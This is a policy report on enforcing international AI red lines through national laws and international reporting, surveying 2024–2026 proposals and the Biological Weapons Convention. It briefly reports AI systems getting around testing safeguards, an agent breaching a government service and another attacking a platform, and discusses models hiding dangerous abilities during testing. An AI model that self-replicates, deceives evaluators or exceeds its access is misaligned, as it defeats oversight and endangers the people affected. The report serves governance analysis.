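# National laws with international reporting as a minimal way to enforce AI red lines

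## AI red lines and the minimal enforcement model

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on what AI systems do, or on what people do with them, that nobody may cross whatever the benefit. It allows no amount of the prohibited conduct, whereas ordinary safety rules set a permitted level, such as a dose or speed, that regulators adjust as evidence comes in. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil society campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

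Enforcement of a red line can be heavy, with international inspectors and sanctions, or very light. In the lightest version, each state bans the behaviour in its own law and reports to an international body, without outside inspections. This minimal model appeals mainly because it needs hardly any new institutions, but most doubts about it arise for the same reason.

### Two red lines

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself, or sets up working copies, without human approval. An AI model is a large file plus the software that runs it, so a copy on a rented server works as well as the original, and switching off the original does not stop the copy. Human approval separates the forbidden act from routine work, such as when an engineer tells an AI agent to start ten more instances of itself.

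Weapons uplift is help from an AI system that makes it materially easier to build biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction. Much of this definition depends on the word "materially", which is hard to define. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* points out that what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. For example, a paragraph with nothing new for a trained chemist may contain the information a beginner lacked.

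The same article, co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. A rule that police may not run a certain kind of video surveillance is a limit on uses, which applies to people. Limits on behaviours apply to the system itself, even when a person has asked for something legitimate, so an AI agent may not spy through webcams to complete an errand. The law usually enforces limits on uses by punishing offenders afterwards, but for behaviours it can also set design requirements before release, as it does for aircraft.

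Replication is clearly a behaviour. Weapons uplift is on the border between behaviour and use, because a person wants the weapon and the system supplies the help, though the *Global Call* lists it among behaviours. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where national law in these jurisdictions prohibits anything about general-purpose AI, it mostly prohibits particular uses. Developers and regulators can test for a dangerous capability before release, whereas authorities can act on a use only after someone has misused the system or suffered harm.

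Small differences in wording can change what a red line prohibits. The World Economic Forum text forbids AI systems to copy themselves autonomously. The *Global Call* gives the example of a ban on developing or deploying systems *capable* of replicating without authorization, even if they never do so. This wording might already cover any frontier model (a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) that can rent and administer servers. A state could therefore report in good faith that it fully complies with the first version while breaching the second.

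### How the minimal model works

Under the *Global Call*, enforcement would combine an international treaty, national laws that implement it, and an impartial technical body that verifies compliance. The minimal model keeps the treaty and the national laws but replaces the technical body with one that does little more than receive reports. The model has four steps.

1. Governments agree on a shared prohibition. Diplomats negotiate the text, and technical experts have to tell them what would count as a breach. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, warns that vague definitions give parties an opening for non-compliance.
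2. Each state turns the prohibition into national law. This is national implementation, a state's duty to carry out an international commitment through its own laws, agencies and courts. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, counts legislation, regulations, new institutions and the enforcement of rules as parts of it. A statute with no agency behind it covers only the first.
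3. Each state reports. Usually a national authority, the office that a government puts in charge of a treaty, gathers the facts and writes a declaration, the state's own account of its activities or laws. Declarations come round on a schedule. An incident report is a prompt notice that a specific dangerous event has happened.
4. An international body receives the reports, files them and passes them to the other parties. It may remind states that are late. It has no power to ask whether a report is true.

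The third step is more complicated for AI because private companies run most frontier models. A ministry will know largely what the companies have told it, so its declaration will be a self-report based on the companies' own self-reports. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments and concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify.

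Reporting differs from verification, in which others check whether a state's report is true. A United Nations paper divides verification into monitoring the parties' activities, analysing the information technically, and judging compliance. Under the minimal model, each state does its own monitoring. Other governments may still judge compliance, using information from their intelligence services and the press. Inspection goes further by having outsiders visit sites or examine systems and records directly.

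### A ladder of enforcement

The minimal model is the third of six rungs, in order of how much a state gives up.

| Rung | What a state accepts | Who can challenge its account |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of principle | A public statement that the behaviour is unacceptable | Critics and the press |
| National law | A domestic ban with penalties | Its own courts and regulators |
| Law with reports | The ban, plus declarations to an international body | Other states, informally |
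| Law with reports questioned by peers | Written or oral questions, sometimes grades | Other states or experts they appoint |
| International audit | Scheduled checks of records and systems | Staff of an international body |
| Inspection with sanctions | Visits it cannot easily refuse, and penalties for breaches | Inspectors, backed by other states |

Proposals for AI agreements describe the more demanding forms of enforcement in detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals that specify concrete verification or enforcement measures, and one source listed up to a hundred policies. The most demanding proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods and a coalition of states respond to violations, starting with diplomacy and economic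 sanctions.

Arms control agreements vary widely in how strictly they verify compliance. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) rated 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification, based on factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties exchange declarations without inspections, scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged only about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, and treaties with many parties had weaker verification even where the weapons were equally dangerous.

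The index rates the design of a treaty, not how often violations were detected, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. Still, the low score for biological weapons makes it hard to believe that danger alone leads states to accept stricter measures. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties to transfer to AI fairly easily, but expect deep access to systems or training data to be much harder to obtain.

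### Why states might stop at reports

Sovereignty is the clearest reason a state might prefer the minimal model to international inspection. Under the minimal model, a state's own police and judges decide what happened on its territory. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that inspection is reciprocal, so a government that wants to inspect a rival's laboratories has to open its own.

Even states that intend to comply with an agreement can have good reason to refuse inspections, because inspectors may learn their military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Often no level of access does both. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without them.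 The most successful deal of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count.

Their model gives a condition for an agreement to survive with no inspection at all. Slightly condensed, it reads:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret arms effort costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and success is worth G more than being caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the cheat stands to lose. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for good behaviour. The cheat loses S if the effort succeeds, since a new weapon soon becomes obvious, or if the effort fails and the rival's own intelligence detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below one, discounts the future. A deal without inspections can therefore hold if τ is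 high, as with battleships, or if G is small.

For AI, τ is probably low because satellites can detect a data centre but not which model is running in it. G may be small for autonomous replication, since it is hard to see what a government gains from software that copies itself without permission. It is larger for weapons uplift if the state has its own weapons programme. Building missiles in secret has a high cost k, but breaching an AI red line may just mean skipping tests and safeguards, which saves money. The inequality therefore suggests that the minimal model might work for replication but is less likely to work for weapons.

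Inspectors could also learn a company's training methods and pass them on. This fear may be exaggerated. UNIDIR and VERTIC report that the chemical industry had similar worries about inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that they did not come true. Those inspections use "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. Reporting carries some risk too, because Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reporting as a form of openness from which a rival may infer things the state left out.

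Speed is another argument for the minimal model. Negotiators can quickly copy a reporting duty from an older treaty, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that researchers had yet to examine many practical questions about AI verification in any detail. In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel of government experts preferred agreements that parties can verify, but advised that where states find this impossible, they may consider going ahead by other means. In a later book, Vaynman finds that rivals sometimes deliberately choose lightly monitored agreements. States that used to rely on informal understandings adopt such agreements as a hedge when domestic political changes, such as a new leader, make the future uncertain.

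Leaving out verification makes a treaty easier to sign, but it may make states less willing to comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same.

### The lowest common denominator

The last reason for requiring only international reports is to include rival governments. The lowest common denominator of a negotiation is the strictest rule that the least willing participant will accept. The phrase is usually negative, but the *Global Call* uses it to argue that red lines are feasible, because even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders.

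Whether a weak agreement with all the major powers is better than a strong one without them depends on how the harm spreads. A self-copying AI system or a pathogen does not stay in the country whose law was lax, so one unrestrained developer can undo much of what the others achieve. Companies may also move to wherever the rules are loosest. If risk instead added up country by country, a treaty that cut it by nine tenths in countries responsible for half would be much better than one that cut it by a tenth everywhere. The *Global Call* cites the Mine Ban Treaty as proof that determined coalitions can write binding law without the largest military powers. The treaty does show this, but it is a poor guide here because a country that clears its own minefields is safer whatever its neighbours do.

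There is a case for including every state that hosts a frontier developer, even if the rules have to be considerably less strict. But they can only be weakened so far, because a rule that changes nothing is worthless however many governments sign it. Supporters of the staged approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with transparency and confidence-building and add stronger commitments later, as arms control has often done. The risk is that governments point to the weak treaty as proof that they have already acted.

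### Two tests

Whether a particular reporting system is worth having depends on whether its reports give others information they could not otherwise trust, and whether the system changes behaviour.

Other governments learn little when a state declares that it has passed a law against autonomous replication, because anyone can read the statute. A declaration that no replication occurred last year would give them new information, but they have no particular reason to believe it. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe the worst case, in which a violator uses the reporting system to claim a "clean bill of health". A report can be both informative and credible if it contains details that others can compare with a second source, or an admission that embarrasses the state making it.

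The second test is harder, because good compliance figures are weak evidence that a rule changed anyone's conduct. Raustiala distinguishes compliance, meaning conduct matches the rule, from effectiveness, meaning the rule changed conduct as desired. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect even though the quotas restrained almost nobody. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so the reports failed the first test too. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue more generally that states often comply because they wrote treaties asking for little more than they would have done anyway.

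An AI treaty could easily repeat the problem with the whaling quotas. Several leading companies already have internal policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a treaty that obliged states to require such policies would have high compliance in its first year without changing any models. Conversely, Raustiala notes that low compliance does not by itself mean low effectiveness. A state that misses a demanding testing standard may still test far more than it would have without one.

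## What Chinese, Western and joint proposals ask states to do

None of the best-known proposals from 2024 to 2026 for governing dangerous AI relies only on national laws and international reporting. Those that name specific red lines also include outside checks on states, while the texts that governments have signed contain no red lines. States could arrive at the minimal model by removing verification from one of the ambitious proposals, or by adding a prohibition to one of the modest texts they already accept.

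### Scientists, campaigners and UN officials

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing. They met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI, and the signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no AI system should:

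- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things.

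The rule on copying requires human assistance as well as approval, so an engineer who tells an AI agent to start ten copies of itself and then leaves the room may have broken it. The rule also covers new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model could not train its own successor unless a person approved and helped. The rule on deception is important to any system of reports because if a model hid a dangerous ability during testing, its developer's report and the ministry's declaration would both be false, even though no person had lied.

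The Beijing statement relies first on national governments for enforcement. Each government would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that it knows which advanced systems exist within its borders and can stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would then adopt requirements that match a global standard. Developers would have to show, by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a red line. The signatories go beyond ordinary national implementation by proposing that a country should have access to global markets only if an international audit finds that its regulations meet the standard.

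Under this wording, the auditors would examine a country's rules without necessarily entering a laboratory. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how well states oversee the safety of their airlines. Auditing regulations exposes far fewer secrets than inspecting AI systems, but it also provides less information, because a company can ignore even excellent regulations.

The trade penalty would put strong pressure on a small country whose AI companies depend on exports. It would probably be much weaker against the United States or China, because both have large home markets and few other countries could afford to shut them out.

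The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025. It proposes a treaty, national laws and a technical body. It calls for red lines that are "clear and verifiable", with the same thresholds for every provider of advanced AI. It also calls for robust enforcement but names no penalty, so it is less specific on that point than the Beijing statement.

The campaign's deadline is the end of 2026, and governments will almost certainly miss it. By 5 December they had not agreed on a list of red lines and were even further from a treaty text. In November, Guterres asked for a framework within a year, which in effect sets a new deadline in late 2027. He wants the framework to be globally inclusive, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so the next secretary-general will have to hold governments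 to the new deadline.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called more directly on governments to agree on red lines and to establish independent verification of AI safety on 7 September 2026 (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). He aimed the appeal at countries that host AI companies and countries in those companies' supply chains. This group is much smaller than the UN membership, and it includes states that have no frontier developer but make chips or chipmaking machines that developers cannot do without. A prohibition across this group would cover most of the danger, and the supplier countries could put some pressure on the others to comply.

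### Texts that governments have signed

Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, but others can still sign. The leaders cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems.

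They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

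The most ambitious request asks governments only to explore an institution, which they can do by sending someone to a meeting. The request for mandatory testing is also odd, because it is addressed to companies, and only governments can make a test mandatory for everyone. The idea of convening states deserves more attention than it has received. Under the minimal model, a report is filed and nothing further has to happen. If a report of a crossed threshold automatically led to a meeting, other governments could at least question the reporting state in public, and no state would have to admit inspectors.

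Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a smaller group of governments went into more detail in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government lists these signatories: nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Early press reports gave six governments and ten companies.

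The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. Those authorities would oversee compliance, and independent third parties would evaluate it. Developers promised to provide ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

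Whistleblowers could make national reports much more reliable, because an employee who contradicts a company's account gives the ministry a second source. Other countries would benefit only if the ministry passed the information on, and a government that wanted to protect a national champion might withhold it.

The wording on incident reports is more cautious. The heading commits everyone to information sharing and early warning, but in the text below, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The information they would share is fairly broad. It includes serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system and earlier warning signs of serious harm, so it could include near misses.

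The Paris Declaration's structure is closer to the minimal model than that of any other text governments have signed. National authorities apply the rules, governments and companies exchange information, and there is no international inspector. However, the declaration does not prohibit any behaviour, legally require states to legislate, or provide for an international body to receive the reports.

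*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety centre CeSIA criticized the declaration as weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA helped to organize the *Global Call*, so it holds the declaration to a high standard, but the text supports its criticism. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets outsiders test its models can therefore continue as before, and one that allows very little access can argue that more would be disproportionate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described the same pattern in other agreements.

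Missing signatories weaken the agreement further. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. An AI system that escapes from a developer outside the group can still harm people in all nine signatory countries.

Britain, which signed in Paris, will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In a speech on 30 November, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

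According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. The minimal model requires the same order, with a shared rule first and national laws afterwards. Britain will therefore be asking other states to sign before it has a dedicated law of its own to show them.

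The compact is hard to place on the ladder without a draft, because "independent checks" could mean company-hired auditors or inspectors from an international body, which are several rungs apart. Its main advantage over the Paris text is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could reduce the compact to a statement of principles.

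### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, scientists and company heads briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on AI and international security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their proposals.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that countries cooperate in three areas. The first was narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was a system for states to assess frontier models and check that others keep their commitments. The third was common standards for testing models and a way to notify other countries of AI incidents that matter for global security.

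A narrow ban plus incident notices would come very close to the minimal model, but Amodei had good reason to ask for verification too. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is the easiest agreement to sign, because nearly all governments have already renounced the weapons themselves, but it may also be among the hardest to trust. A state with a secret weapons programme has a lot to gain from breaking the ban, and Coe and Vaynman's condition is hardest to meet in that case.

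Amodei's example is also narrower than the Beijing rule on weapons, because it limits a use of AI rather than the behaviour of the system. A state could add his ban to its criminal code without regulating its AI companies.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. The definition has to come first, because otherwise one government may classify a break-in by an AI agent as a cyberattack, another as a software fault and a third as a company's private business, and only some of the cases would be reported. Bengio also asked for international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design.

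Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar request for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents. He also asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about emerging threats. Altman and Amodei both run companies that new rules would bind, and reporting an accident is a much smaller burden for a company than having to stop building something. Their support is good evidence that the industry would cooperate with incident reporting, but not that reporting would restrain anyone.

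The strongest suggestion about reports came from Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that an autonomous AI agent had attacked in July. He suggested making it mandatory to share full agent traces, which record what an agent did at each step. Most incident reports are summaries, and readers have to trust whoever wrote them. With a trace, an outside expert could follow the agent's actions and compare them with the victim's logs. Companies would probably resist, because traces can reveal how they build their agents and which weaknesses the agents exploited. A rule could let them black out such details or limit who may read the trace.

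None of this commits the Council to anything. According to the Reuters report *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), the United States and China remain divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. Both have a veto, so the Council cannot impose a rule that either rejects.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

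Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). When asked which guardrails, he said the standard ones. Semafor reported that Bessent told CNBC the talks would concern best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Rivals can easily share this aim because it restrains third parties without requiring either country to limit what its own companies build.

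In September, China and the United States added a dialogue on AI to their trade consultations for the first time, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 24 September, as Xi visited Washington, Trump did not expect their summit to produce any guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China took the same position. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House that day while Trump resisted curbs, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's account of China's position.

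Two days later, the governments did announce an agreement on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the official Chinese account, describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, reports no major breakthroughs at the summit but cites experts who thought such working contacts could keep problems from escalating.

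The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while China's foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters because the channel has no clear public rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents warrant an alert, or what the recipient should do after receiving one. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

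That danger is also the best reason to expect honest reports. Suppose an American AI agent breaks out of a test and into a Chinese power company's network. The US government would want the Chinese government to know quickly that nobody had ordered it. When an incident stays inside the country, or when an intelligence agency was responsible, the government has no such motive and may say nothing. The channel should therefore work best for accidents that spread from one country to the other.

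It would do less for other countries. EconoTimes also reports that, in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. A notice to Beijing would not have helped Australia. Australia would have needed the wider system of shared reports that its prime minister and 21 other leaders asked for in September.

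In October, the US and China discussed making AI cooperation one of the results of their next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". The support for this is thin, because BigGo Finance, an aggregator, took the phrase from an NBC interview in which Trump also said that the leaders "didn't get into the definition" of it.

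Reuters carried a similar but looser statement from Trump. He told Fox News that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). The Chinese embassy's account of the meeting contains no specific new rules. The safest conclusion is that Trump and Xi expressed a shared interest in guardrails but did not agree on any.

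Bessent described a more concrete result in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This has the form of a red line, though it limits how states use AI rather than how AI systems behave. It also extends what Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

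However, the scope of the new understanding is uncertain. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military operations. An AI system that selects one truck as a target might violate the first version but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

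The November round of the AI dialogue may not have happened. The governments had not announced a separate date by 17 November. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still said the round was scheduled for that month. No report of a session had appeared by 5 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

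### American and Chinese positions on an international body

The minimal model needs national laws and somebody to receive international reports. The Trump administration objects more strongly to the reporting than to the laws. In Shenzhen, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, though its harmful aspects needed careful management. Asked about domestic legislation, Trump was willing to accept reasonable safeguards but not measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value, according to News Made Clear. Trump might therefore accept an American law against autonomous replication, because no company earns money from models that copy themselves without permission. It would be harder to get the administration to accept reporting to a UN office than reporting to other governments, which the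 incident channel already involves.

The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also asks those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It neither offers nor rules out foreign inspection.

Chinese officials have since kept to general language. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that China and the United States will draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Chen Xu, who chaired APEC's senior officials' meeting, said APEC members had reached an important consensus on AI and were focusing on safe deployment and responsible use, according to AsiaOne's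 *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

A duty to report would fit this language fairly easily, but an international audit would require China to go well beyond it. The Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing statement have already accepted the idea of an audit. They signed as individuals, so their signatures show that the idea is respectable among Chinese experts but are weak evidence of what the government would accept.

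Experts have also disagreed about what the dialogue should focus on. Fortune reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as a way to make stability last. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in Washington suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could slow even that.

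Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the two countries to move on sooner from incident notices, which are useful only after something has gone wrong, and next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Abiri thinks an idea that has become American policy stands in the way. Yet Bessent had included pre-release checks on advanced systems in the expected US agenda for November, though China's public summary of the agenda did not list them. If both governments want to discuss such checks, the talks would bring them closer to the minimal model than the incident channel does, because testing requirements need national rules that each side could then report on.

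Neither government trusts the other much. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The day after the summit, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks, but he insisted that the rivalry would not affect the understanding on military AI. A country that expects its rival to cheat will give little weight to the rival's declarations. It may still sign an agreement that requires only declarations, because signing commits it to so little.

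### Where the proposals stand on the ladder

The table places each proposal on the ladder of enforcement. Its last column gives the likely result if negotiators removed verification, audits and penalties but kept the rest.

| Proposal | Date and backers | Main demand on states | Rung | Without the stronger parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists | Register advanced models, align national rules, tie market access to an audit | International audit, with a trade penalty | National law |
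| *Global Call* | September 2025, civil society campaign | Agree on verifiable red lines by the end of 2026 | International audit or higher | Law with reports |
| Türk's appeal | 7 September 2026, UN human rights chief | Agree on red lines and independent verification | International audit or higher | National law, or only a declaration |
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026, 20 countries and the European Commission | Share incident reports, explore an institution for verification | Declaration of principle | Incident reports without a ban |
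| Amodei's proposals | 23 September 2026, head of Anthropic | Narrow bans, verification, incident notices | International audit or higher | Law with reports |
| US-China channel | 26 September 2026, both governments | Notify each other of AI incidents | None: reports without a ban | The same |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies | Apply national standards, support outside evaluation of companies, share information | Declaration of principle | The same, without outside evaluation |
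| Shenzhen understanding | 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Declaration of principle | The same |
| Guterres's request | November 2026, UN Secretary-General | Develop a framework with independent oversight within a year | International audit or higher | Depends on the framework |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027, Britain | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks | Undecided | Probably a declaration of principle |

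The *Global Call* and Amodei's proposals are the most likely to become the minimal model. Both start from an agreed prohibition, so a government that refused verification could still accept the rest, with a duty to report in place of the checks. The Beijing statement would fall just short of that model. Each government would learn from its register about the AI systems on its own territory, but the text does not oblige it to share that information abroad. Negotiators would have to add such a duty, for example by requiring an annual summary of the models on each register.

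Governments are currently more likely to move toward the minimal model by starting with weaker measures. Incident reporting has the widest support of any measure here, and no other is backed by both superpowers and so many of the companies concerned. Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked for it, the signatories of both multilateral texts endorsed it in some form, and the United States and China have agreed to a bilateral version.

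Incident reports alone leave states free to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, whereas a red line would set a threshold. If autonomous replication were illegal everywhere, a government that learned of a case would have to treat it as a breach, investigate it under its own law and report it, even if the copies had done no damage. Under the arrangements of late 2026, the same government could call the case an unusual test result and not report it.

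## Biological Weapons Convention: national laws and annual declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only main treaty on weapons of mass destruction without a verification system. It bans the weapons completely, leaves each state to enforce the ban through its own law, and has come to include a written report that states are supposed to file every April. This is very close to the minimal model of national laws with international reporting. States have been filing since 1987, long enough to see how many report, what they write and whether anyone reads the reports.

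### The ban and the duty to enforce it

The convention came into force in 1975 and had 189 parties by mid-2025. Article I bans them from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use them as weapons. The article doesn't name specific microbes or technologies. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but keeping the same culture for use in a weapon is illegal.

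Many analysts think this broad wording is why the ban still covers the life sciences after five decades, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of meeting reports by Richard Guthrie. But it also makes legality depend on purpose, which can't be determined from a list of buildings and staff. A red line on weapons uplift would have a similar problem because it also depends on the user's intent. A ban on autonomous replication would be easier to apply, since server logs may show whether anyone approved a copy.

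Article IV requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent" the forbidden activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The duty covers companies and universities as well as government laboratories, and continues when the government changes. The convention does not specify what national laws must contain.

Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 shows that a state can prohibit these weapons with a short law. Its main section closely follows the wording of Article I, applies it to every person and sets a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. In 2001, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act extended the ban to transfers of biological weapons and to British people and companies acting abroad. It also required laboratories to notify the government if they held certain dangerous pathogens, and it gave the police powers to check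 their security. Courts can use the 1974 act to punish someone who makes a weapon, but the later rules give the authorities a better chance of stopping that person in time.

A good implementing law does both. It also controls exports, because Article III forbids states to help anyone else acquire biological weapons. The law needs an agency with enough money to enforce it. At a meeting in August 2025, the Philippines called budget allocation "the highest form of policy implementation".

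The agency also needs a legal right to demand information. Many countries have not given this right to the officials who prepare their annual declarations, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a machine transcript of the same meeting. These officials have to ask other ministries and laboratories for information and cannot require them to answer. A ministry reporting on private AI companies would be in a worse position, so a national AI law should include this power from the start.

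No one can tell from the convention's own records how many parties have an adequate law, or any law at all. One of the annual forms covers legislation, but only states that file a report complete it, and no official is responsible for tallying the answers. In 2024, 113 of 187 parties filed, so at least 74 gave no account of their laws that year. A separate Security Council committee reviews national laws meant to keep weapons from non-state actors.

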